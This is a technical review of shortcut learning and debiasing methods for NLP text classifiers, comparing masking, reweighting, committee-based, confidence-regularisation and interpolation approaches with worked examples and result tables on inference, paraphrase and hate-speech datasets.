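One run of the full search on MNLI cost about $10 in model fees. Ravuru and Srivastava also repeated the first two stages with an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and again found rules for overlap, negation and length.

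### Shortcuts that no token list can contain

Most of the rules that UNMASK verified on MNLI can't be expressed as a list of tokens, because they concern word overlap, length or combinations of words across the two sentences. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied the search to RewardBench2, a dataset of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, nine of the ten strongest features in one part of it concerned length and format, such as having more than 300 words or more than three bullet points. But UNMASK can only find features that a line of code can check, and its developers acknowledge that it misses topic, style and meaning.

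Zhang and colleagues used a program to infer a grammar from the training texts of nine hate speech datasets, then searched for grammatical fragments that predict the hateful label. In one dataset, "Trump is" was such a fragment. The training data included a hateful post calling Trump narcissistic, and a classifier then flagged a post that merely said he was wrong about the United States never having been great. Masking "Trump" or "is" in every text would be a clumsy way to deal with this.

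To decide which fragments are spurious, they compare classifiers:

*RS* = *D*(local) − *D*(global)

*D* is the fall in the probability of the hateful label when the fragment is removed from a hateful post. The local value comes from a classifier trained on the dataset in question, and the global value comes from the average of the classifiers trained on each of the nine datasets. If removing "Trump is" lowers the probability by 30 points locally and by 5 points globally, *RS* is 25 points. The comparison works for fragments peculiar to one dataset, but it should work badly for identity words, which Zhang and colleagues found in almost all nine, because the global classifiers would share the bias. They identify those words separately, with PMI and a program that recognises names of groups.

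Shortcuts based on concepts are even harder to capture in a list of words. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, give the example of restaurant reviews in which most texts about food are positive. A classifier trained on them may call a review positive because it mentions a Thai steak, even if "Thai steak" never occurred in training. Words for the same concept have similar representations, so what the classifier learns about burgers and salsa carries over to Thai steak.

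They had ChatGPT mark which texts contain a concept. On restaurant reviews that people had already marked for "service", it was right 90.4% of the time. They then measured bias by comparing accuracy with and without the concept:

Bias = [*A*(positive, with) − *A*(positive, without)] − [*A*(negative, with) − *A*(negative, without)]

*A* is accuracy on texts with the given label. If mentioning music raises a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 90% to 95% and lowers it on negative ones from 89% to 82%, the bias is 5 + 7 = 12 points, although overall accuracy hardly changes. DistilBERT had a bias of 12.1 points for music after ordinary training on IMDB reviews.

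For each of eight concepts, Zhou and colleagues masked the ten words with the highest PMI and retrained DistilBERT. The bias for music fell to 8.3 points, and the bias for style in shoe reviews fell from 11.6 to 10.3. Across the eight concepts, the bias shrank for six and grew for two, and its average size fell from 4.9 points to 4.4. Ten words are few for a concept as broad as style, whose list included "stylish", "vibe" and "Swedish". A longer list might reduce the bias more, but it would also remove more of the reviews' content.

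Adding texts worked better than removing words. ChatGPT inserted the concept into existing reviews with the rarer label, for example by adding a sentence about a zoo's limited café menu to a complaint about its signs. This reduced the average bias to 2.7 points and slightly raised accuracy on texts with the concept. The developer still had to name the concept first.

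## Does a biased model's failure mark a bias-conflicting example?

A committee needs no list of tokens, but it relies on models with limited data, capacity or training time learning the shortcut before the task. At that stage, a model gets bias-aligned examples right and bias-conflicting ones wrong, so the examples it gets wrong are the ones to up-weight.

A biased model's failure is not enough to show that an example is bias-conflicting. A model that has learned only the shortcut will get bias-conflicting examples wrong, but it may also fail on other examples because the label is wrong, the class is rare or the text is difficult. Its errors are also useful only if the main classifier would otherwise learn the same shortcut.

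### What the errors contain

Liu and colleagues examined the errors that Just Train Twice (JTT) up-weights. They looked for the worst group, meaning the one on which ordinary training does worst. On text, they found (in per cent):

| | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Worst group's share of the training data | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Share of the worst group that is among the errors | 67.1 | 96.9 |
| Worst group's share of the errors | 2.2 | 7.8 |

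The worst group makes up a larger share of the errors than of the data as a whole, but that share is still small. On MNLI, the figures imply that the first model got about 30% of the training pairs wrong. Based on each group's error rate and size, about 96% of these errors had no negation word in the hypothesis, and only about 3% were pairs that the negation shortcut would mislabel. Some of the others may conflict with another shortcut, such as word overlap.

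On CivilComments, the first model's errors amount to about 11% of the training comments, which is also the share of toxic comments. The worst group must be a toxic one, because even the smallest non-toxic group makes up 2% of the training data, according to counts in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026). So the first model probably missed most toxic comments of every kind. JTT therefore seems to have mostly up-weighted the rare class, including toxic comments that mention an identity, which are bias-aligned if the shortcut is "identity means toxic".

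Results from Idrissi and colleagues fit this explanation. On CivilComments, JTT raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 61.3% to 67.8%, and sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally often raised it to 67.5%. Up-weighting a rare class can help, but it doesn't require a biased model.

### Mislabelled examples

Suppose someone adds ten mislabelled reviews to the 1,000 in the running example, such as rave reviews that don't mention Spielberg but are labelled negative. No committee member predicts the wrong labels, so LWBC's formula gives each of these reviews a weight of 50. Together they weigh 500, compared with about 83 for the ten bias-conflicting reviews. The 100 bias-aligned reviews weigh about 109, and the 890 original reviews that don't mention Spielberg weigh about 873 if every member is right about them. The mislabelled reviews make up 1% of the data but 32% of the total weight.

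Mislabelled reviews get higher weights than bias-conflicting ones because nothing in the text supports their labels. A negative Spielberg review contains criticism, which a few committee members may recognise. LWBC's distillation could make the problem worse. As the main classifier learns to recognise such criticism, the weights of the bias-conflicting reviews fall, but the mislabelled reviews keep a weight of 50 until the classifier memorises them.

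Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* that research on noisy labels treats low-loss examples as clean and plays down the rest, whereas research on spurious correlations treats high-loss examples as informative and emphasises them. Generalised cross-entropy, which Learning from Failure uses to make its auxiliary model biased, was originally a way to reduce the effect of wrong labels on training.

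Label errors can do severe damage on images. JTT's worst-group accuracy on bird pictures fell from 84.6% to 56.5% when 10% of the training labels were wrong, and to 2.7% when 30% were, according to figures that Jo and colleagues take from Oh and colleagues. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) found that JTT mainly up-weighted the mislabelled images.

On text, the effect depended much more on the method. Jo and colleagues flipped random training labels in CivilComments and measured the worst-group accuracy of BERT, in per cent:

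| Method | No added noise | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 69.0 | 57.6 | 57.2 | 50.1 |
| AFR | 66.2 | 64.6 | 65.4 | 63.3 |
| KNN-RAD | 69.6 | 65.0 | 62.7 | 62.9 |
| POTER | 71.0 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 63.1 |

AFR is the closest of the four to JTT. It trains an ordinary model, then retrains the last layer with more weight on the examples the model did badly on. It lost only three points on text, but on bird pictures it fell from 88.3% to 52.9%. Jo and colleagues think it did well on CivilComments because it hardly up-weighted anything. Strong weights hurt validation accuracy when labels are noisy, so tuning led to nearly equal weights. AFR also balances the two classes, which helps on this dataset. The result therefore doesn't show that a biased model's errors remain informative on noisy text. The table also leaves out LWBC, JTT and ordinary training.

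Randomly flipped labels may be an easy kind of noise for a language model to handle. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (2022) reports that BERT is robust to artificially added noise in text classification, but not necessarily to noise from automatic labelling rules. Methods designed for noisy labels helped little in either case.

Real labelling errors can also follow the shortcut. If annotators label harmless tweets in African American English as toxic, a model that associates the dialect with toxicity will predict those labels. A committee would give these tweets low weights, but they would still strengthen the shortcut and leave fewer correctly labelled tweets to contradict it.

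#### Remedies

Oh and colleagues propose selecting examples by the biased model's uncertainty instead of its loss. A good model confidently predicts that a rave review mislabelled as negative is positive, so the method doesn't select that review. A scathing review of a Spielberg film contains conflicting evidence, which should make the model uncertain. They prove for a simplified binary task that the most uncertain examples are no more likely than average to have wrong labels, whereas high-loss examples are more likely to have them.

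This method needs a model with low confidence on bias-conflicting examples, but a strongly biased model is confidently wrong about them. Oh and colleagues therefore penalise overconfidence, the opposite of what Learning from Failure does. On bird pictures, their method scored 82.8% with the original labels and 81.8% with 30% noise.

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* limits how complicated the weighting rule can be. A simple rule can pick out negative reviews that mention Spielberg, but not ten randomly mislabelled reviews.

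POTER, the method of Jo and colleagues, doesn't use a biased model. It starts from a small reference set of validation examples in which the shortcut fails. Each training example is compared only with reference examples that have the same label, using features from a pretrained model. The weight is

*w*ᵢ = exp(−*f*ᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(−*f*ⱼ/τ)

where *f*ᵢ measures how much harder it would be to turn the training data into the reference set if example *i* counted for more, and τ controls how unequal the weights are. A mislabelled rave is unlike the negative reviews in the reference set, so it should get a low weight. POTER worked very well on images, but its advantage on CivilComments had disappeared at 30% noise. It also requires the developer to know the shortcut in order to build the reference set.

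### Too few errors

JTT stops training its first model early because a model that fits every example leaves no errors to up-weight. This can happen with pretrained encoders. Idrissi and colleagues found that some models reached 100% training accuracy even on the worst group. Ravuru and Srivastava could not use JTT on CivilComments because BERT's error rate was too low, at about 3%. Liu and colleagues had an error rate almost four times as high, presumably because they used different training settings.

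The choice of when to stop training the first model is also coarser for text. Idrissi and colleagues considered stopping after 40, 50 or 60 passes through the bird pictures, but after only one or two passes through the text datasets.

When a biased model makes fewer errors, a larger share of them may also be mislabeled examples, which models tend to fit last. If 1% of all examples are mislabeled, they can make up at most 9% of the errors when the error rate is 11%, but up to a third when it is 3%.

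LWBC should be less vulnerable to memorisation. Its members are small, and each is trained on the labels of only a small subset, so most of its errors are on examples outside that subset. A strong text encoder could still make the members accurate on those examples. If they were accurate because they had learned the task, their remaining errors would be a poor guide to the shortcut.

### Different shortcuts in the two models

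LWBC's committee members and main classifier are all small heads on the same frozen network. A developer adapting the method to text might instead fine-tune the whole encoder as the main classifier and keep the small heads for the committee. An informal experiment from 2026 suggests that these two kinds of model can rely on different features.

In the experiment, classifiers learned from texts in which two features always occurred together. For example, one class contained Spanish-language code and the other contained English prose. Each test text had only one of the two features, as in Spanish prose or English code, to show which feature the classifier had learned. The main tests covered 663 pairs drawn from 37 features and used Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. In one version, the whole model was fine-tuned. In another, the classifier was a *probe*, here a linear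 classifier applied to the frozen model's internal activations, averaged over the text.

A single number for each feature, its *feature strength*, predicted most of the results:

log-odds of following *A* rather than *B* ≈ *s*(*A*) − *s*(*B*)

If language has a strength of 5 and code a strength of 3, the odds of following language are e², or about 7 to 1. On pairs not used to estimate the strengths, the winner predicted by this rule was correct 92.4% of the time for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes.

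However, a feature's strength for probes was only weakly correlated with its strength for fine-tuning. Probes mostly followed whichever feature changed the averaged activations more. Fine-tuned models responded much more strongly to features such as a short inserted string than expected from those averages. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually steered the fine-tuned model towards it but barely affected the probe.

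The experiment didn't include a committee, so applying its result to one is an inference. Suppose positive reviews in the running example also tend to be more formal. The small heads might learn formality while the fine-tuned classifier learns the name. All 30 heads would then correctly label a casual, negative Spielberg review, and its weight would be only 0.98. The committee would correct for a shortcut that the main classifier doesn't use. Distillation would help only if the heads could learn the name from the frozen features.

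A probe that read only the point just before the model answered agreed more closely with fine-tuning, so heads placed there might work better. The developer could also fine-tune the auxiliary models, which would take more compute. The experiment only weakly supports either option, because its features were perfectly correlated, leaving no bias-conflicting examples in the training data, and its probes were simpler than LWBC's two-layer heads. Automated tools also did much of the work, and the author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong.

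It provides some evidence about larger language models. Lying and sycophancy were among the weakest features, and largely remained so in a model with 27 billion parameters. Size alone evidently doesn't make a fine-tuned classifier learn the subtler of two features when either one fits the data.

There is firmer evidence of what happens when a biased model captures the wrong shortcut, or only one of several. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, planted two shortcuts in sentence-pair tasks and debiased BERT against one of them. One method reduced the weight of examples that a model using the targeted shortcut would get right. The first two columns of figures show how often BERT's predictions agreed with each shortcut, where 50% means no reliance. All figures are in per cent:

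| Task and training | Targeted shortcut | Hidden shortcut | Accuracy without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, ordinary | 90.2 | 75.0 | 67.6 |
| Synonyms, reweighted | 48.6 | 99.9 | 67.1 |
| Pronouns, ordinary | 92.4 | 72.7 | 50.2 |
| Pronouns, reweighted | 47.4 | 100.0 | 51.1 |

Reweighting stopped BERT from relying on the targeted shortcut, but BERT switched almost completely to the hidden one and got no better at either task. A committee whose members rely on different shortcuts might avoid this, but Ravichander and colleagues tested only biased models that relied on a single shortcut.

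### Choosing the settings

How early to stop, how much to up-weight and how many examples each member sees all affect which errors count. Developers usually choose these settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. Idrissi and colleagues measured how much this matters by also selecting models on average validation accuracy. These are worst-group accuracies on the test data in per cent, averaged over two image and two text datasets:

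| Method | Selected on worst group | Selected on average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| JTT | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Drawing classes equally often | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Equal-sized groups | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 |

Without group labels for selection, JTT lost 19.7 points and did worse than ordinary training. Even with them, its average lead over ordinary training was only 0.6 points. On MNLI, JTT scored 67.5% and ordinary training scored 67.6%, although Liu and colleagues had reported an improvement from 67.9% to 72.6%. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method, which may have put JTT at a disadvantage because it has six settings to tune and ordinary training has four.

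The labelled validation set can be small, at least for images, but it is harder to know which groups to label. Liu and colleagues reduced their validation set to 119 bird pictures without lowering JTT's worst-group accuracy.

Later methods still have this requirement. Jo and colleagues compare seven methods that train without group labels, including their own, and all seven use group labels on the validation data. The reported gains of such methods therefore apply to developers who already know what the shortcut is, even if training doesn't use that knowledge.

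### Whether the bias leaves the representation

A classifier can stop following a shortcut while still representing the feature behind it. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested this by training probes on BERT's internal representation of sentence pairs. One probe predicted whether the hypothesis appeared as a continuous string of words in the premise.

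They used *compression* to measure how easily the probe could extract this information. Compression is the number of bits needed to transmit the probe's labels without the representation, divided by the number needed with it. A score of 1 means the representation doesn't help, and a score of 4 means it cuts the number of bits to a quarter.

One debiasing method, *debiased focal loss*, is a form of example weighting. It multiplies each example's loss by (1 − *p*)^γ, where *p* is the biased model's probability for the correct label. With γ at 2, an example gets a weight of 0.01 if *p* is 0.9 and 0.81 if *p* is 0.1. The table gives results for models trained on MNLI, including accuracy in per cent on the HANS pairs where the shortcut fails:

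| Model | Compression | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained BERT, not fine-tuned | 1.9 | n/a |
| Ordinary training | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Product of experts, small biased model | 3.9 | 13.2 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.3 | 18.4 |
| Debiased focal loss, small biased model | 4.7 | 57.6 |

The focal-loss version here trained both models together. It did best on HANS, but the shortcut feature was also easiest to extract from its representation. Raising γ from 1 to 4, which strengthens the debiasing, made the feature easier to extract.

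The pattern doesn't always hold. On SNLI, confidence regularisation and one version of the focal loss improved accuracy on HANS but left overlap slightly harder to extract than ordinary training did. The correlation between robustness and extractability ranged from −0.26 to 0.76 across seven combinations of dataset and bias. It was positive in six of them, but each correlation is based on only six to eight models.

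Mendelson and Belinkov note that a feature that is easier to extract isn't necessarily harmful, since a classifier may need to recognise word overlap to treat it with caution. Ravichander and colleagues add that a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information. The practical risk is that the feature will be readily available to the classifier if someone later fine-tunes it on new data with the same bias. LWBC can't remove such a feature from its frozen backbone, because it trains only the layers on top.

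## What debiasing costs in accuracy

Predictions based on a shortcut are usually right as long as new texts resemble the training data, even though the shortcut is a bad reason for them. A classifier that stops using the shortcut therefore tends to lose some accuracy on texts where the shortcut still correlates with the label. Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how common those texts are.

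Take two invented classifiers. The first follows a shortcut and scores 95% on bias-aligned texts and 50% on bias-conflicting ones. The second is debiased and scores 90% on both. If *a* is the bias-aligned share of the test data, the first classifier's overall accuracy is 95*a* + 50(1 − *a*), which equals 90 when *a* is 40/45. The debiased classifier therefore wins only when fewer than about 89% of the texts are bias-aligned. In general:

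break-even share = gain on bias-conflicting texts / (gain on bias-conflicting texts + loss on bias-aligned texts)

Training data can easily exceed that share. In the running example, 100 of the 110 reviews that mention Spielberg (91%) are bias-aligned. On those 110 reviews, the shortcut classifier would score 90.9% and the debiased one 90%, so a developer who tests only on similar data would choose the shortcut classifier. After the bad film, when 10 of 110 are bias-aligned, the shortcut classifier would score 54.1% and the debiased one would still score 90%.

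The same formula, applied to LWBC's losses on bias-aligned photographs, gives a break-even share of 85% for hair colour but only 64% for heavy make-up.

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, but only where the rest of the text leaves the label in doubt. In a lukewarm review, for example, the director's name helps predict the label, so a classifier that ignores it will make more mistakes. A good classifier can label a clear rave without the name. A model that makes better use of the rest of the text should therefore lose less accuracy when it stops using a shortcut.

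### Losses that better training could avoid

Debiasing can also lower accuracy in ways unrelated to the shortcut. Masking may remove words that carry meaning, heavy weights make the classifier learn mostly from a few examples, and training may become unstable. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between these causes, so a developer needs other measurements.

Measuring accuracy by group can help explain why a debiased classifier is less accurate. Suppose the classifier had used the name "Spielberg" as a shortcut for predicting a review's label. If accuracy falls only on bias-aligned texts, where the shortcut gives the right label, the likely reason is that the classifier can no longer use it. If accuracy also falls on reviews that never mention Spielberg, something else has gone wrong, because the name didn't help the classifier there.

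As another test, *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) put the biased model back, using a product of experts trained on MNLI and combining the two models' predictions at test time as well as during training. Accuracy on MNLI returned to the level of ordinary training, but performance on HANS became as poor as before debiasing. The biased model's features only described how the words of the two sentences overlap, so overlap alone could make up for what the main classifier had lost. A shortage of examples may still have contributed to the loss, because a product of experts trains the main classifier only weakly on pairs that the biased model already gets right, and putting the biased model back would also correct errors on those pairs.

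The accuracy lost to masking depends on how much meaning is removed along with the words. In the MNLI experiments of Li and colleagues, constant masking caused a 0.6-point loss, which masking by probability avoided.

*Token Masking Improves Transformer-Based Text Classification* (2025) proposes replacing each token with the mask token at a fixed probability during training. A developer could use this as a control by masking as many random tokens as the list of suspected words would. If random masking lowers accuracy only a little and masking the listed words lowers it a lot, the loss comes from those particular words. People could then try to label the texts with the listed words masked. If they can't do it either, some of those words carry meaning and should be removed from the list.

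For up-weighting, a standard formula estimates how many equally weighted examples would be as informative as the weighted ones:

*n*(effective) = (Σ *w*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ²

If every committee member is right about the 890 reviews that don't mention Spielberg, the 1,000 reviews are equivalent to about 680 under the weights from the earlier example of a committee of 30. Adding the ten mislabelled reviews from the previous section reduces that to 92. The formula is exact only for simple averages, so it is only a rough guide for a neural network. The developer can check it by training in the ordinary way on 680 randomly chosen reviews and seeing how much accuracy drops.

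Instability is the easiest cause to detect, because the developer can check for it by repeating the training with different random seeds. If the best runs match the accuracy of ordinary training but the average doesn't, the method is unreliable.

### Masking and LWBC on the same text

There appears to be no published study that runs both masking and LWBC on the same text data. The nearest substitute is to compare two separate studies that share datasets. Li and colleagues tested DBR, their masking method, on MNLI and QQP with BERT, and Cheng and Amiri tested LWBC on the same two datasets with the same model. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, first with ordinary training and then with the method:

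| Test set | DBR | LWBC |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 → 84.5 | 84.4 → 83.2 |
| HANS | 62.4 → 68.6 | 60.7 → 60.2 |
| QQP | 91.0 → 90.7 | 89.1 → 89.6 |
| PAWS | 33.5 → 41.8 | 40.8 → 49.2 |

On question pairs, both methods gained just over eight points on PAWS and lost almost no accuracy on the standard test. On natural language inference, DBR gained six points on HANS with no loss on the standard test, while LWBC lost a little on both. These results are only weak evidence that masking works better, because LWBC used settings meant for images and the two studies' baselines on PAWS differ by seven points. DBR also differs a lot from masking a fixed list of words, because it keeps the original text in training. Neither study covers hate speech, where the case for masking is strongest.

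Li and colleagues compare DBR with a method that reweights examples using a single biased model. Reweighting matched DBR's 68.6% on HANS but reached only 81.4% on MNLI, which suggests that masking can lose much less accuracy. However, they took the reweighting figures from an earlier paper, and reweighting did far better than DBR on PAWS.

### Confidence regularisation

Utama and colleagues argue that earlier debiasing methods lose accuracy because they learn too little from bias-aligned examples. Their method, *confidence regularisation*, trains on every example but adjusts how confident the classifier should be about each one.

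The method first trains a *teacher*, an ordinary BERT classifier, and a biased model. Let *p*(*j*) be the teacher's probability for class *j* and β the biased model's probability for the correct label. The method flattens the teacher's prediction:

*s*(*j*) = *p*(*j*)^(1 − β) / Σ *p*(*k*)^(1 − β)

A new BERT then learns to reproduce *s* instead of the original label. As β increases from 0 to 1, *s* shifts from the teacher's prediction to an even spread over the classes.

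Suppose the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on two Spielberg reviews, one positive and one negative, and the biased model predicts "positive" with probability 10/11 from the name. The target for the correct label falls to 0.57 on the positive review but only to 0.94 on the negative one. The classifier still learns that the first review is positive, but with much less confidence.

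On natural language inference, confidence regularisation raised accuracy on HANS from 61.1% (standard deviation 1.1) to 69.1% (1.2) over five runs, while accuracy on MNLI's matched development set stayed at 84.3%. A product of experts reached 69.2% (2.6) on HANS but lost 1.6 points on MNLI's matched test set. On FEVER, confidence regularisation also raised in-distribution accuracy, from 85.8% to 86.4%.

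Some of this success has little to do with bias. Training a new BERT on the teacher's unflattened predictions raised accuracy to 64.4% on HANS and 84.6% on MNLI, which accounts for about 40% of the gain on HANS. Flattening may therefore have lowered MNLI accuracy by 0.3 points, a loss hidden by the benefit of learning from a teacher, although a difference that small could be chance.

QQP was harder. Utama and colleagues report accuracy separately for duplicate and non-duplicate questions, in per cent with standard deviations over five runs. On PAWS, the shortcut "overlap means duplicate" is right on the duplicates and wrong on the rest:

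| Training | QQP, duplicates | QQP, others | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.4 ± 0.3 | 92.5 ± 0.3 | 96.9 ± 0.3 | 9.8 ± 0.4 |
| Product of experts | 80.8 ± 0.2 | 93.5 ± 0.1 | 71.0 ± 2.3 | 49.9 ± 2.3 |
| Confidence regularisation | 85.0 ± 0.7 | 91.5 ± 0.4 | 91.0 ± 1.8 | 19.8 ± 1.3 |

On PAWS, the two methods gained nearly the same amount on other pairs for each point they lost on duplicates: 1.5 points for the product of experts and 1.7 for confidence regularisation. Overall accuracy would stay the same if duplicates made up 61% of the pairs for the product of experts, or 63% for confidence regularisation. Utama and colleagues say that confidence regularisation, their method, finds a balance point on PAWS, but it lost less on duplicates mainly because it changed less. On QQP itself, where a little over a third of the pairs are duplicates, both methods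 score about 89% overall.

Utama and colleagues' explanation is convincing. Word overlap alone is enough to label almost 80% of QQP's training pairs correctly, and the biased model labels 53% of them correctly with more than 80% confidence, compared with 12% on MNLI. Flattening the targets on half the data leaves the classifier with little to learn from. When they added 2,500 PAWS pairs to the training data, confidence regularisation reached 77.05% on the remaining PAWS pairs, compared with 71.63% for ordinary training on the same mixture. The method seems to need a reasonable number of examples whose labels the shortcut doesn't predict.

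### InterpoLated Learning

A more recent attempt to avoid the cost mixes examples together inside the model. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, train a very small BERT as an auxiliary model and call the examples it gets wrong *minority* examples and the others *majority* examples. The main classifier then trains on minority examples as they are. For each majority example *i*, the method picks a random minority example *j* with the same label and replaces the encoder's representation of *i* with a mixture:

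*z* = (1 − λ) *f*(*x*ᵢ) + λ *f*(*x*ⱼ), with λ drawn evenly from 0 to 0.5

For example, mixing a positive review of a Spielberg film with a rave about a Steven Seagal film weakens the trace of Spielberg's name but keeps the positive opinion and the correct label. On average, a quarter of the mixture comes from the rave. No example loses weight, so in principle the classifier keeps learning from all of them.

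Korakakis and colleagues compared the method with others, including their own run of confidence regularisation. The classification tasks are CivilComments and FDCL18, a set of about 100,000 tweets that crowd workers labelled as normal, spam, abusive or hateful. All the classifiers are BERT, and the figures are accuracies in per cent with standard deviations over five seeds:

| Test data | Ordinary | Confidence regularisation | InterpoLated Learning |
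|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.9 ± 0.3 | 84.7 ± 0.6 | 84.6 ± 0.5 |
| HANS | 62.4 ± 1.3 | 71.9 ± 1.8 | 75.6 ± 0.7 |
| FEVER | 88.4 ± 0.4 | 87.1 ± 0.4 | 87.8 ± 0.6 |
| FEVER Symmetric | 55.9 ± 1.6 | 62.4 ± 1.9 | 68.7 ± 0.8 |
| QQP | 90.2 ± 0.5 | 89.8 ± 0.4 | 89.8 ± 0.5 |
| PAWS | 33.8 ± 0.6 | 52.7 ± 1.5 | 56.9 ± 1.0 |
| CivilComments, average | 85.2 ± 0.3 | 84.2 ± 0.5 | 84.7 ± 0.7 |
| CivilComments, minority | 63.5 ± 0.9 | 67.2 ± 1.2 | 73.9 ± 0.3 |
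| FDCL18, average | 81.3 ± 0.2 | 76.3 ± 1.2 | 78.8 ± 0.6 |
| FDCL18, minority | 35.6 ± 2.5 | 55.9 ± 1.9 | 61.2 ± 0.7 |

Debiasing produced large gains with little loss of accuracy. On the three sentence-pair tasks, in-distribution accuracy fell by 0.3 to 0.6 points, about as much as it varies between seeds.

The abstract says that the method helps minority examples "without compromising accuracy on majority examples". The results on FDCL18 don't fit that claim. Average accuracy fell by 2.5 points, several times the spread across seeds. Minority accuracy rose by 25.6 points, so accuracy on the other tweets must have fallen by more than 2.5 points. If minority tweets were 5% of the test set, for instance, accuracy on the rest would have fallen by about 4 points. The paper's limitations section acknowledges that the method can reduce in-distribution accuracy.

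The new run of confidence regularisation doesn't confirm that the method can debias without losing accuracy. It lost 1.3 points on FEVER, where Utama and colleagues had reported a gain, and 5 points on FDCL18. Its 52.7% on PAWS is surprisingly high. Most PAWS pairs are non-duplicates, so Utama and colleagues' separate results for duplicates and non-duplicates imply an overall score of about 40%.

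Some debiasing methods also made accuracy on FDCL18 less stable. The standard deviation of average accuracy was 0.2 points with ordinary training, 0.6 with InterpoLated Learning, 1.4 with JTT and 2.3 with a product of experts, which had the lowest average accuracy of all the methods, at 69.5%.

One experiment makes me hesitate to trust all of the paper's numbers. With 5% of the training labels wrong, ordinary training reportedly scored 41.8% on MNLI and 44.3% on CivilComments, which is worse than random guessing on a two-class task. In Jo and colleagues' tests on CivilComments, twice as much noise lowered most methods' worst-group accuracy by only a few points, so something other than the noise probably went wrong in this experiment.

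The gains carry over to larger models. With debiasing, T5-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters, improved from 78.9% to 84.5% on HANS and from 51.2% to 65.1% on PAWS. That comparison gives only out-of-distribution scores, so it doesn't show how much in-distribution accuracy larger models lose, if any.

### Who bears the errors

Accuracy counts every error equally, but a wrongly deleted post and a missed threat harm different people. In another invented example, 80 of 1,000 posts are hateful. Before debiasing, a classifier catches 60 of them and wrongly flags 92 harmless posts. After debiasing, it catches 50 and wrongly flags 46. Accuracy rises from 88.8% to 92.4% and the false positive rate halves, but ten more hateful posts stay online.

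Ramponi and Tonelli's masking roughly halved false positives on identity mentions, but they didn't report recall, so their classifier may also have missed more abuse. UNMASK's rules made BERT flag fewer harmless comments but miss more abuse.

Wang and colleagues, who found that none of six common debiasing methods improved every fairness measure, also tried training with explanations. They added a penalty to the loss:

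*L* = *L*(task) + α *L*(debias)

*L*(debias) is the average importance of identity words to the prediction, measured by a method such as integrated gradients. α was chosen based on a combination of accuracy and fairness on validation data.

For comments about race in the Civil Comments data, one version with integrated gradients lowered BERT's accuracy from 79.0% to 78.0%. It also narrowed the gap in the share of toxic comments missed, between comments mentioning Black and white identities, from 8.9 to 2.1 points, which is worth the lost accuracy. Another version was tuned to narrow the gap in false positives, but it widened that gap from 1.0 to 3.7 points and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points.

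A classifier can also narrow the gap between groups without catching more abuse. If it misses 30% of toxic comments about one group and 21% of those about the other, it can close most of the gap by missing 28% of those about the second group. Wang and colleagues report the gaps and overall accuracy, but readers can't rule this out from those figures.

A similar doubt applies to the most striking result, which concerns how much a prediction changes, on average, when a comment names a different racial group. A gradient-based penalty brought this change to 1.473, and adding training data balanced by group and label brought it to 0.000. The comparison doesn't include accuracy, and a classifier that gives every comment the same score would also get 0.000.

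Prompting worked better. Telling Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, not to rely on stereotypes made its predictions depend less on the group named. Its accuracy rose from 69.6% to 70.4% on comments about race and from 77.5% to 80.5% on comments about religion. It was still less accurate than fine-tuned BERT, which scored 78.4% on race and 85.9% on religion.

#### The effect of the training distribution

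In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, Iftimie and Zinn (2020, posted again in 2025) studied dialect in FDCL18. They trained RoBERTa together with an *adversary*, a second classifier that predicts from RoBERTa's representation whether a tweet is in African American English (AAE) or white-aligned English. RoBERTa learns to label the tweet while making the adversary fail. The *alternating* version trains the two in turns. The *gradient negation* version trains them together and updates RoBERTa in the direction that increases the adversary's error.

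The result depended on the training data. Both training sets had equally many tweets in each dialect. In the first, AAE tweets were more often abusive than white-aligned ones, as in the original data, and debiasing barely changed the disparity. For the second, Iftimie and Zinn discarded white-aligned tweets until both dialects had the same mix of labels, and here debiasing did narrow the gap. The next table gives errors in that second setting as a percentage of all tweets in the dialect:

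| Training | Wrongly abusive or hateful, AAE | Wrongly abusive or hateful, white-aligned | Wrongly normal, AAE | Wrongly normal, white-aligned | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 6.5 | 77.7 |
| Alternating | 13.0 | 10.5 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 77.0 |
| Gradient negation | 12.0 | 8.9 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 74.9 |

This barely helped people who write in AAE, because RoBERTa wrongly put about as many of their tweets into the two offensive classes as before. The gap narrowed because it made this mistake more often with everyone else's tweets. (The first two columns also count abusive tweets labeled hateful and hateful tweets labeled abusive.) However, RoBERTa missed fewer offensive tweets in both dialects.

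The 2.8-point loss from gradient negation has a different source, a rise in the share of tweets wrongly labelled as spam from 8.4% to 12.0%, which more than accounts for it. Mistaking tweets for spam has no obvious connection with dialect, so the loss looks avoidable. Iftimie and Zinn don't report how much results vary across random seeds, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

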